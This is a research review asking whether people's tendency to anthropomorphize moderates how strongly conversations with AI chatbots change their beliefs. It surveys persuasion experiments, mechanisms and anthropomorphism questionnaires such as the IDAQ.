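# Individual differences in anthropomorphism as a moderator of AI influence on beliefs

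## Anthropomorphism, belief change and what a moderator is

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, above all mental states such as feelings, beliefs and intentions, to something that is not human. People anthropomorphize dogs, storms, cars and now conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, and some do it far more readily than others. Experimenters have found that a short conversation with an AI can change what a person believes about politics or conspiracy theories. It is an open question whether people who readily see a mind in a machine also change their beliefs more after talking to one. If so, the average figure for AI persuasion is too low for some people and too high for others, and a safety test that reports only the average will not identify the people most at risk.

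### One word for several things

Researchers use "anthropomorphism" loosely, so it helps to distinguish three concepts. *Trait anthropomorphism* is a person's general, fairly stable tendency to anthropomorphize animals, nature and machines. Psychologists mostly measure it with the 2010 Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ). *Perceived mind* is the set of mental capacities that a person attributes to one particular AI at one time. Somebody with a low trait score can still come to think that the chatbot they talk to every night understands them. A *humanlike cue* is a feature of the AI, such as a voice, a warm tone or the word "I", that can lead people to anthropomorphize it. A designer can add or remove a cue without changing anything about the user.

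Phillips and de Visser (2026), writing about robots in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, most want their colleagues to distinguish the cue from the attribution. They give the example of a robot with two "eyes" that moves away when a person walks up to it. From the same cues, one onlooker might conclude that the robot is frightened and another that it is politely making way. An onlooker who knows robot design might decide that the eyes are there only to put people at ease, and attribute no mind to the robot at all.

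Unlike a trait anthropomorphism score taken before a person meets the AI, perceived mind can be a result of the conversation. A user who finds an argument convincing may decide afterwards that the AI must be clever. So if people who see more mind in a chatbot also changed their beliefs more, it is unclear which came first.

### Who anthropomorphizes more

The standard account of why people differ comes from Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, who proposed three psychological causes.

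The first is knowledge, which they call "elicited agent knowledge". People know more about being human than about being anything else, so that knowledge comes to mind first when they reason about something unfamiliar. On this account, children and newcomers to a technology should anthropomorphize more. People who know how the thing works should do it less, and so should people who enjoy effortful thinking, since they are more likely to correct a first guess.

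Another cause is the wish to predict and control one's surroundings ("effectance motivation"). Deciding that a printer is being stubborn is a kind of explanation, and it suggests what the printer might do next. People who strongly desire control or dislike uncertainty should therefore anthropomorphize more, as should almost anyone faced with a machine that behaves unpredictably. The remaining cause is the wish for company ("sociality motivation"). Lonely people should find human qualities in objects because they lack human company.

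The loneliness prediction is the famous one, but it has not held up well. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, repeated the original work with 885 Americans recruited online and found little or no sign that lonelier people anthropomorphized more. The control prediction did better. The less controllable people thought a gadget was, the more they anthropomorphized it. Neither result is about chatbots. Unlike gadgets, chatbots answer back, so loneliness could still affect how much people anthropomorphize them.

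White and Remington found that 56% of the autistic adults they surveyed personified objects, a result that *Imagining Others' Minds*, a paper on children's role play, also discusses. This is puzzling for the knowledge factor because, if anthropomorphism draws on knowledge of human minds, people who find other minds hard to read should do less of it. White and Remington suggest that anthropomorphism may sometimes come from difficulty in reading minds, but they did not measure how well their participants understood emotions, so the puzzle remains unresolved.

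A high trait score is therefore ambiguous. The person might want control, or might never have thought about how the machine works. If high scorers turned out to be easier for an AI to persuade, inexperience with AI could be the real reason.

### What kind of mind people see

People perceive minds along more than one dimension. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) showed website visitors 13 characters, including a frog, a family dog, a baby, an adult man, a dead woman, God and a "sociable" robot named Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one question, such as which is more capable of feeling pain. The 2,399 completed surveys covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgments. The researchers averaged the ratings for each character and examined which capacities varied together across characters.

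Two dimensions accounted for nearly all of the variation. One, called Experience, covers the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and rage. The other, called Agency, covers self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought. For an AI, "intelligence" is a plainer word for this second dimension and avoids confusion with AI "agents". People can rate the same being high on one dimension and low on the other. Respondents thought God had a great deal of intelligence but little experience.

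The dimensions also correlated with different moral reactions. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with its intelligence and only 0.22 with its experience. How painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.26 with intelligence and 0.85 with experience. The two kinds of perceived mind may also go with different reactions to an AI's arguments, so that people who think a chatbot knows a lot respond differently from people who think it has feelings.

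A researcher who asks people only whether a chatbot is conscious will not learn which kind of mind they attribute to it. In Gray and colleagues' analysis, consciousness loaded almost equally on the two dimensions, with a loading (roughly, a correlation with the dimension) of 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on intelligence.

The study is weaker support for claims about differences between people. The two dimensions describe how 13 characters differ from one another on average, and only one of the 13, the robot Kismet, was a machine. The description of Kismet that respondents read also referred to "his own signals", which is a humanlike cue. When Gray and colleagues split respondents by gender, age, religion, politics and other characteristics, 23 of 234 comparisons were statistically significant, where chance alone would give about 12. In one of the 23, Republicans credited the robot with less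 intelligence than Democrats did.

### Predictors, moderators and mediators

Asking whether anthropomorphism "matters" for AI influence can mean several different things. Suppose, for example, a school runs a review class before an exam and chooses who attends by lottery.

Last year's grades are a *predictor* of this year's. Good students do well whether or not they attend the class, so earlier grades forecast results but don't show whom the class helps. Now suppose the class adds ten points for students who missed a lot of school and two points for those who missed none. Absence is then a *moderator*, because the size of the class's effect depends on it. Suppose also that the class works because students who attend it do more practice papers at home. Practice is then a *mediator*, because the class has its effect through it.

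The same distinctions fit in one line of algebra. Let T be 1 for people who talk with a persuasive AI and 0 for a control group, and let A be a person's trait anthropomorphism score. Then

change in belief = b₀ + b₁T + b₂A + b₃(T × A) + error

and the AI's effect on a person with score A is b₁ + b₃A. If b₃ is zero and b₂ is not, the trait is a plain predictor: high scorers' ratings drift more over the session, or less, with or without the AI. Only b₃ measures moderation. A study that gives everybody the persuasive conversation and then correlates trait scores with belief change cannot separate b₂ from b₃, because it has nobody with T = 0.

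Perceived mind is the natural candidate for a mediator. A warm voice might lead a user to credit the AI with understanding, and so to accept its advice. Phillips and de Visser propose the same sequence for robots, in which a cue prompts an attribution and the attribution shapes the response. In their account, a person's general tendency to anthropomorphize strengthens or weakens these links. They offer this as a framework for research, so each link still needs to be tested separately.

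### How far AI moves people on average

Conversations with AI can change people's beliefs, which has to be true before anthropomorphism can moderate the change. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a model set up to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, and reading a 200-word message from the same model moved it by about 6. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

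Newer work found a slightly larger immediate effect and tracked its decay for longer. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, elite competitive debaters had an effect of 8.3 points relative to a control conversation, and the effect of AI systems was 4.6 points larger. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was small but still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

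These effects extend beyond policy opinions. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that an AI that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably change the usual effect, but forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoned counterargument changed it greatly.

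That finding is a reason to doubt that anthropomorphism explains much. If information accounts for most of an AI's persuasive effect, the kind of mind people imagine behind it may not matter much. A result from Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) is consistent with this. When they made an AI write at human length and speed, participants rated it 7.5 points more humanlike, but its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The restricted AI also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeming human. It does show that any persuasive benefit from seeming more human was too small to make up for the lost claims.

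All of these figures come from people who had agreed to have a conversation in a study, and the results look different in everyday use. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, these shifts are 1 and 21 percentage points.

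The effect of AI on beliefs varies a lot with the circumstances. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared AI with human persuaders by pooling seven studies with 17,422 participants. Its search ended in May 2025, before the contests with elite debaters. The average difference in persuasiveness was close to zero, at 0.02 standard deviations, but about 76% of the variation between results was beyond what sampling error would produce. The choice of language model, the format and the topic together seemed to explain most of this variation. However, Hölbling and colleagues warn that a statistical model with five such terms fitted to only twelve results can explain much of the variation by chance.

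That 76% describes differences between studies, not between people. It does rule out a single fixed "effect of AI" that applies everywhere, and since the effect depends on the model and the topic, it is reasonable to ask whether it also depends on the listener. The averages are compatible with this, because a mean shift of ten points could come from everyone moving by ten, or from one person in five moving by fifty and the rest not moving at all.

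Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that giving the AI personal information about its listener, such as their prior attitude, age or politics, added only 0.43 points to its effect. Tailoring the message therefore gained little, but this is weaker evidence against large individual differences than it appears, because the same message could still move some people much more easily than others.

The more direct approach is to test characteristics of the listener as moderators. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether 14 of them moderated AI's advantage over human persuaders, and two were significant: how much the person agreed at the outset and how much they knew about the issue. This comparison would not detect a trait that made someone easier to persuade by the same amount whether the persuader was human or AI.

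## Why seeing a mind in an AI could make it more persuasive or less

Seeing a mind in a chatbot could make people easier to persuade, because they would treat it as somebody worth listening to, or harder to persuade, because people also argue with other minds and sometimes judge them foolish. Four mechanisms could link perceived mind to influence. Under two of them, people who readily anthropomorphize should change their beliefs more after talking to an AI, and under the other two they should change them less.

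In all four mechanisms, trait anthropomorphism matters only if people who score high on it see more mind in the particular AI they are talking to. The trait's effect on the belief shift is then roughly its effect on perceived mind multiplied by the effect of perceived mind on the belief shift. Suppose someone one standard deviation above average on the trait sees 0.3 standard deviations more mind in a given chatbot, and each standard deviation of perceived mind adds 2 points to the belief shift. The trait then adds only 0.6 points. The trait could therefore be a weak moderator even if perceived mind has a strong effect on persuasion.

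### Habits from human company

The oldest of the four ideas is that people respond to machines socially. Communication researchers call this the "computers are social actors" paradigm, and *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) applies it to chatbots that try to change minds. An AI greets the user, refers to itself as "I" and takes turns in the conversation. These cues trigger habits the user learned with other people, such as giving a helpful stranger the benefit of the doubt, returning a favor and not contradicting somebody to their face, which make it easier to go along with what the AI says. If the habits are stronger in people who see more of a mind in the AI, those people should shift their beliefs further.

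However, Wardle and colleagues also note that people respond socially to machines even when they consciously know the system is artificial. If these social habits are that automatic, they may not require any belief in a mind. People who score low on anthropomorphism would then show them about as much as people who score high, and the trait would not moderate the AI's influence.

Politeness can change what people report without changing what they believe. After a pleasant argument, a user might report a view slightly closer to the AI's out of courtesy. This shift should shrink if the researcher asks again a month later.

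People also bring defensive habits from dealing with other people, such as resenting pressure and worrying about losing face when corrected. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which persuasive machines with fewer social cues provoked less resentment, and others in which people worried less about being judged by a computer. So someone who treats a chatbot as a person might trust it more but also resist it more. The usual prediction, that social responses increase influence, assumes that the trust outweighs the resistance.

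The kind of influence researchers measure also matters, because how people feel about a disagreement is a different outcome from how far they move on the issue. In two experiments by Hruschka and Appel (2026), people's views on an issue became less polarized after they talked with a chatbot that argued against them. When the chatbot listened actively and seemed receptive, participants also felt more warmly toward human opponents, showed more intellectual humility and were more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them.

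### A lowered guard

A conversational style could also make an AI more persuasive by weakening a reason to doubt it. Many people assume that machines are mechanistic and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions, a mental shortcut researchers call the "negative machine heuristic". Somebody who relies on it will discount a machine's advice about, say, a frightening diagnosis. If the machine chats fluently about the user's own question, the assumption is less likely to come to mind, so the user discounts the advice less.

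Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with false health advice. They told 477 online participants that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the assistant one question from a prepared pool and received misinformation in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants trusted the more conversational assistant more, and a weaker negative machine heuristic statistically explained the difference. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before they collected data.

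They also varied whether participants could check the answer. Some had no way to check, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a fact-checking button, which was compulsory for one group and optional for another. According to Penn State's account of the experiment (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*), the icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with a choice did so. People who choose to check may be more skeptical to begin with, so the compulsory button is a fairer test of whether checking lowers trust.

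Liao and Sundar measured how credible participants found the assistant and its information, but not whether their beliefs changed. A chatty style could raise the credibility of the ginger claim from very low to fairly low without leading anyone to give up on chemotherapy.

If this mechanism holds, people who readily anthropomorphize should already be inclined to credit a machine with judgment, so they are less wary to begin with. They should be more open than others to persuasion by any AI, including one with a dry style, and a chatty style should make less difference to them than to people who score low on anthropomorphism.

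People also stereotype machines favorably, as more objective and accurate than humans. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI fact-checkers in an experiment with 291 US adults and found that trust depended on how strongly the interface brought this stereotype to mind. Making an AI seem less like a machine could therefore lower trust in some ways and raise it in others.

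### Not bothering to argue

Seeing a mind in an AI could also make it less persuasive, because people may argue more with something they think has a mind. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments, run with Jung, in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI chatbot and others believed they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both conditions, with instructions to move participants toward the opposite of their starting position. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and were more persuaded.

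In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said that it could not genuinely hold an opinion, or that its position was effectively hard-coded. There seems little point in arguing with something that can't change its mind, so people defended their own position less and became more open to the opposing one. On this account, someone who sees a mind in the AI will argue back and should be harder to persuade.

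The mental capacity that matters here is the ability to hold an opinion and revise it, which belongs with intelligence rather than experience. A user who thinks a chatbot gets lonely but cannot change its mind would still have no reason to argue with it.

Tomaino compared people who thought they had a human partner with people who thought they had an AI. This comparison doesn't show whether, among people who all know they are talking to an AI, those who see more of a mind in it argue more.

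Ballot and colleagues also expected the AI label to increase persuasion, partly for the same reason, but found the reverse. Their 554 participants came from the US and UK and had negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine. In the two main conditions, participants debated Claude Sonnet 4 about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. One group knew they were talking to an AI, and the other thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Claude had the same instructions in both groups. Relative to people who chatted about the fire department, participants' confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 8 points with the AI label and about 14 with a human label.

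The researchers found no clear difference in counterarguing, though the estimate was higher with the AI label. Their measure differed somewhat from Tomaino's, because they asked people afterwards whether they had thought of ways they disagreed, which people can do without typing any disagreement. They also asked the AI-label group how far the AI acted intentionally and could have chosen to respond differently. If seeing less of a mind made people easier to persuade, those who gave lower ratings should have shifted their beliefs more, but the correlation between ratings and belief shifts was 0.02.

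There are some reasons to be cautious about the human label's advantage. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have left a more credulous group in that condition. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral, which statistically accounted for 3.9 points of the difference. But they gave those ratings after the debate, and people who had just changed their minds may have rated their partner more favorably.

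The two sets of experiments differ most in their topics. When to exercise matters little to most people, but people who distrust a vaccine may care a great deal about who is correcting them. Arguing back may also have a different effect when the AI has plenty of evidence, because each objection gives it something specific to answer. A person who argues could therefore hear more good counterarguments than one who doesn't. Tomaino's mechanism should be most reliable when the AI has few facts to offer.

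### The wrong kind of mind

People can also attribute a mind to an AI and think poorly of it, which Wardle and colleagues call "negative anthropomorphism". Their examples come from transcripts of a 2024 experiment with DebunkBot, a chatbot that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. One unconvinced participant told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Users who see the AI as naive or gullible can dismiss its arguments without answering them, which reduces its influence.

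These transcripts show that the reaction exists, but they are weak evidence that it causes resistance. People determined to keep a belief will find some fault with whoever challenges it, so a participant may accuse the chatbot of naivety only after deciding not to change their mind. Another participant in the same set complained that the chatbot was "an AI model that can't distinguish nuance" and believed whatever it read. This complaint seems closer to denying that the chatbot has a mind than to attributing a foolish one to it.

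An emotional manner could have a similar effect by making an AI look less competent. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant then argued against the experts, with the same prewritten arguments for everyone. It was warm towards some participants, using greetings, praise and emojis. For some, it explained its points in terms of their job, studies or hobbies.

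The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal references alone cut this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Adding both cut it by only 3.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This pattern doesn't fit the simple explanation that warmth makes an assistant seem incompetent, because warmth should then have reduced the effect with or without personal references. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may clash with a neutral tone and suit a warm one.

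People's decisions followed a different pattern from their confidence. Between 54% and 60% of participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Neither warmth nor personal references detectably changed this advice-taking rate (the share of disagreements with the AI in which a person switches to its answer). So a mechanism could affect how people feel about a question without affecting what they decide.

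The study also hints at which kind of perceived mind might matter. People who trusted the assistant's competence more shifted further, and people who trusted it more emotionally shifted less, when the other kind of trust was held constant. This looks like the division between intelligence and experience, with the two related to persuasion in opposite directions. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the conversation, and the two kinds correlated at about 0.77. When two measures overlap that much, a statistical model can give them opposite signs because of a small group of people who scored high on one and low on the other.

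### An experiment that varied both label and tone

If seeming human made much difference to an AI's influence, the effect should show up in an experiment that varies both what people believe about the AI and how it talks. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 955 people. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. They rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against it. The researchers randomly varied whether they introduced the model as an AI or as an "expert", and whether they instructed it to write neutrally or in a humanlike conversational tone.

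Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs. Neither the label, the tone, nor any combination of them made a significant difference. In a further analysis, the data favored a model without label or tone over a model with them by a factor of about 518,000. But that comparison tested the larger model's six extra terms together, so it does not rule out a small effect of one of them.

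The "expert" label was also imperfect, because it suggests competence as well as humanity and not everybody took it to mean a person. In their final comments, 45% of participants in the expert condition clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Belief change did not differ significantly between those who described a human and those who suspected an AI.

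The main limitation for studying individual differences is that an average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. If a humanlike tone increased the belief shift by 4 points for half the participants and reduced it by 4 for the other half, Boissin and colleagues would have found no effect of tone.

The spread of the results would not have revealed it either. In Ballot and colleagues' AI-label group, belief changes had a standard deviation of 16.7 points. Adding hidden reactions of plus or minus 4 points would raise that to about 17.1, too small an increase to detect with a few hundred people per condition. The only practical way to find such a pattern is to measure the trait and test the interaction. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the result "does not mean that source effects never matter" and that the team planned to study individual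 differences.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy and attributed it to an expert AI, a human expert or nobody. Support moved by 9.7 points on average. The message was about 1 point less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one, but this difference was not significant. Age was one of five characteristics they tested as moderators, and older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. Participants read a single message and could not argue back, so Tomaino's mechanism could not have operated.

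Boissin and colleagues conclude that the persuasion comes from the facts and evidence. This fits *Just the Facts*, in which the effect persisted through most of the researchers' changes to the conversation. Even if content accounts for most of the persuasion, anthropomorphism could still matter indirectly, because people do not all get the same evidence in a conversation. Somebody who treats the AI as a partner might talk for longer and explain their reasons more fully, and so receive more arguments aimed at what they think. People who score high on anthropomorphism would then show larger belief shifts without being more credulous.

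Perceptions of the source should matter more when there is little evidence. The experiments here only partly fit that idea. Tone made no detectable difference when GPT-4o had real evidence about a conspiracy theory, but it did when Yazan and colleagues' assistant had only opinions about an invented city. The label mattered for a question of taste, the best time to exercise, but it also mattered in the COVID-19 debates, where the AI had plenty of evidence. Goel (2025) likewise reports in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that conversations correcting false political beliefs changed those beliefs more when people thought ChatGPT was a human expert.

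People's opinion of an AI may affect its persuasiveness more than how human it seems. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, and a strong warning beforehand that it was politically biased reduced persuasion by 28%. People can think an AI is biased without thinking it has a mind, but those who readily see intentions in machines may also be quicker to suspect bad ones. If so, two people who score equally high on anthropomorphism could respond in opposite ways, depending on whether they see the AI's mind as fair and knowledgeable or as having an agenda.

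### Telling the mechanisms apart

Two of the mechanisms would produce a positive correlation between trait anthropomorphism and belief shift, and two would produce a negative one, so the correlation alone would not identify the mechanism. A correlation of zero would also be ambiguous, because opposing mechanisms could cancel out. For each explanation, the table gives the expected sign for a person high in trait anthropomorphism and a result that would favor that explanation over the others. The last row covers the possibility that only content matters.

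| Mechanism | Predicted sign | Observation that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Social response: habits such as trust and politeness carry over from human company | Positive, unless resentment at being pushed outweighs trust | High scorers shift more when the AI has done them a favor first, even if its arguments are the same. If the cause is politeness, the gap shrinks when somebody else asks for their opinion later. |
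| Lowered guard: the AI no longer seems to lack human judgment | Positive | High scorers are more open even to a dry AI, and a chatty style adds more for low scorers. Compulsory fact-checking narrows the gap on false claims. |
| Arguing back: a mind that can change seems worth arguing with | Negative | High scorers type more objections. The gap disappears when the AI sends one message that nobody can answer, or when everybody learns that the AI cannot change its position. |
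| Unreliable mind: the AI seems emotional, naive or gullible | Negative | High scorers rate a warm or emotional AI as less competent and shift less. The gap remains with a one-way message but disappears with a neutral tone. |
| Content alone: facts and arguments do the work | About zero | High and low scorers shift equally when they read identical messages. Any gap in open conversation disappears once researchers hold the arguments constant. |

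## Choosing a questionnaire

A researcher needs a trait score for each person to test whether people high in trait anthropomorphism change their beliefs more after talking to an AI. Several questionnaires provide one, but their questions cover quite different things, such as whether fish have free will or whether childhood toys had moods. The most widely used, the IDAQ, has no question about chatbots. Other instruments measure how much mind a person perceives in one particular AI, and people who score high on one kind of instrument do not necessarily score high on the other.

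### How the IDAQ works

Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley introduced the IDAQ in *Who Sees Human?* (2010). Its 15 scored questions cover five mental capacities (free will, intentions, emotions, a mind of its own and consciousness), each asked about once for an animal, once for something in nature and once for a piece of technology. A typical question is "To what extent does a car have free will?" People answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"), and the researcher adds up the answers for a total from 0 to 150.

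Here are the answers of an invented respondent, Nadia:

| Capacity | Animals | Nature | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | Fish: 6 | Mountain: 0 | Car: 0 |
| Intentions | Cows: 7 | Wind: 0 | Technology in general: 0 |
| Emotions | Cheetah: 9 | Environment: 2 | Television set: 0 |
| A mind of its own | Insect: 5 | Tree: 3 | Computer: 3 |
| Consciousness | Reptile: 8 | Ocean: 1 | Robot: 2 |
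| Sum | 35 | 6 | 5 |

Nadia's total is 46. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory-of-mind in brain and behaviour* (Hortensius, Kent and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 46 in a UK sample recruited to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Scores in that sample ranged from 6 to 102, and the middle half fell within 26 points of each other.

Nadia's total is average, but she is not an average case for AI research, because 35 of her 46 points come from animals. Factor analysis, a method for finding which answers rise and fall together, sorts the questions into two groups, with five about animals and ten about everything else. Nadia averages 7 on the first group and 1.1 on the second. Another respondent, Tom, could also score 46 by giving 15 points to animals, 8 to nature and 23 to technology. Tom seems much more likely than Nadia to see a mind in a chatbot,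 even though their totals are the same. Dacey and Coane (2023) also point out in *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism* that animals, unlike cars, really do have minds of some sort. A high animal score may therefore partly reflect knowledge of biology.

So a study of AI should report the two factors separately and analyze the technology questions on their own. That still leaves little data relevant to chatbots, because the two closest questions, about robots and computers, contribute at most 20 of the 150 points.

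The full questionnaire also has 15 control questions about features that are not mental, such as how durable, useful or good-looking something is. Some people give high numbers to almost any question, and this habit alone could make IDAQ scores correlate with other ratings, including ratings of an AI's mind. Researchers can use the control questions to estimate this habit and adjust for it.

### How precise a score is

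The usual measure of a questionnaire's reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when people answer the questions consistently. For k questions whose answers correlate with one another at r on average, standardized alpha is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Hortensius and colleagues found alphas of 0.80 and 0.78 in two samples, and Roberts, Handley and Polito (2024), in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, found 0.87. These figures are respectable, but they depend heavily on the number of questions. With 15 questions, an alpha of 0.80 needs an average correlation between questions of only about 0.21, so a person's answer about cheetahs is a weak guide to their answer about televisions.

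The control questions scored lower, at 0.58 in the first of those samples. That makes sense, since people who rate cameras as lethargic have no reason to rate forests as durable, but it means that adjusting for the control questions will remove only part of the effect of a habit of giving high ratings.

Alpha can also be used to estimate roughly how much error there is in one person's total. The middle half of scores spans 26 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 19 if scores are roughly bell-shaped. The typical error in a single score is then 19 × √(1 − 0.78), or about 9 points. Nadia's 46 is therefore compatible with a true score from about 28 to 64, a range that runs from the lowest quarter of the UK sample to the highest. This makes the IDAQ much better for comparing large groups than for classifying an individual such as Nadia.

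Short versions save time but are somewhat less reliable. Weber, Roessler and colleagues (2024) used nine questions in *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades* and found an alpha of 0.73. *(Hu)man-Like Robots* reports 0.74 in English and 0.70 in German for a five-question version. Totals from the different versions have different maximums, so they aren't directly comparable.

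### Whether the IDAQ measures the right thing

A questionnaire can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, so the first thing to check is how it was developed. The HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University catalog of scales for research on human-robot interaction, scores the *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* at 69% because it met nine of 13 guidelines for scale development. Waytz and colleagues began with 40 candidate questions but had fewer than ten respondents per question. They also did not list all the questions they tried, explain how they chose the number of factors or report how strongly every question related to its factor. These gaps don't show that the IDAQ is a bad measure, but they make it hard for others to check what Waytz and colleagues left out and why.

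A more serious complaint is about the wording. Roberts and colleagues note that deciding whether a tree has "a mind of its own" requires some thought about what having a mind means, so the score may partly reflect familiarity with abstract ideas. In *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale*, David, Stowe and colleagues (2025) add that many people may find such questions unreasonable. Someone who thanks a voice assistant every morning might still answer 0 when asked whether the ocean is conscious, because the question sounds silly.

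The most important test of a questionnaire for AI research is whether its score predicts how much mind people see in something in front of them. Hortensius and colleagues tested this with *Partly Cloudy*, a short Pixar film about a cloud and a stork. They paused the film after 16 scenes and asked participants to what extent the characters had feelings, plans, self-awareness and control over their actions. Among the 241 people in the analysis, these ratings correlated with IDAQ scores at 0.30.

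A correlation of 0.30 is modest, with the two measures sharing about 9% of their variation. If the correlation is no stronger for chatbots, any effect the trait has through perceived mind will be much smaller than the effect of perceived mind itself. The correlation could easily be different for chatbots, because Pixar designs its characters to seem alive to everyone, which may leave less room for viewers to disagree.

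The IDAQ has done worse at predicting responses other than ratings. Weber and colleagues showed 305 people in Germany, Denmark and Canada photographs of 50 house fronts and asked them to describe each house in their own words. A statistical model of language estimated how closely each adjective was associated with human nouns such as "friend" and "grandmother". People with high IDAQ scores did not use more humanlike adjectives. They gave higher ratings when asked directly whether a house had a face or looked friendly, childlike or threatening, but this link was only just statistically significant.

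The adjectives may be the weaker measure here. They were unrelated to people's direct ratings of the same houses, and some were machine-translated before the analysis. Calling a house "cozy" or "lonely" also may not mean seeing a mind in it.

Dacey and Coane showed people an animal's face that looked happy or sad, then asked them to classify a word as positive or negative. People made fewer mistakes when the word matched the face, which suggests that they were reading emotion into the animal automatically. IDAQ scores did not predict the size of this effect in any of the experiments. But in the first experiment, each person saw only three or four examples of each pairing, and nearly everyone classified nearly every word correctly, so the task could barely measure differences between people.

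Neither failure is decisive. Still, the evidence that IDAQ scores are valid comes mostly from other questions that people answer deliberately. For example, according to Dacey and Coane's summary of the original research, high scorers report more trust in machines and judge people who destroy machines or plants more harshly. If people treat chatbots socially out of automatic habit, the IDAQ might miss the relevant differences between people.

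### Questionnaires with plainer questions

The Anthropomorphism Questionnaire asks about people's experiences rather than their philosophical views. Half of its 20 items concern adulthood, such as feeling that a computer or printer is being deliberately awkward, and half concern childhood, such as feeling that a toy was in a bad mood. People rate each item from 0 to 6, so totals range from 0 to 120. In a sample of 289 people, Roberts and colleagues found an alpha of 0.93, higher than the IDAQ's.

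That study is also the best available test of the complaint that the IDAQ's wording is too abstract. The two questionnaires correlated strongly and predicted the same kinds of belief. If the IDAQ mainly measured comfort with philosophical language, it should not correlate so strongly with a questionnaire about sulking toys and stubborn printers.

In the childhood half, adults may misremember what they felt as children. This half also contributes more to the total score. *Anthropomorphic tendencies in autism* (Clutterbuck, Shah and colleagues, 2021) reports averages of 20.8 on the childhood items and 14.4 on the adult items in a UK sample of 492 adults. A researcher interested in how people respond to AI now would do better to analyze the adult items separately.

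The Specific Object Anthropomorphism Scale (SOAS) is worded even more simply. David and colleagues wrote it at a second-grade reading level so that both children and adults could use it. People look at one object and answer "no" (0), "maybe" (1) or "yes" (2) to six statements: that the object has likes and dislikes, needs friends, knows what happens to it, can be excited or bored, can be scared or calm, and knows right from wrong. Total scores range from 0 to 12.

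David and colleagues tested the scale on a single picture of a crocheted cactus with humanlike features. Adults averaged 1.5 points and children aged 5 to 12 averaged 6.6. Between 70% and 88% of adults answered "no" to each of the six statements, so the scale distinguishes poorly between adults, at least for this picture. Adults' scores would probably vary more for a chatbot. David and colleagues suggest adapting the SOAS for AI but say it would need further testing first.

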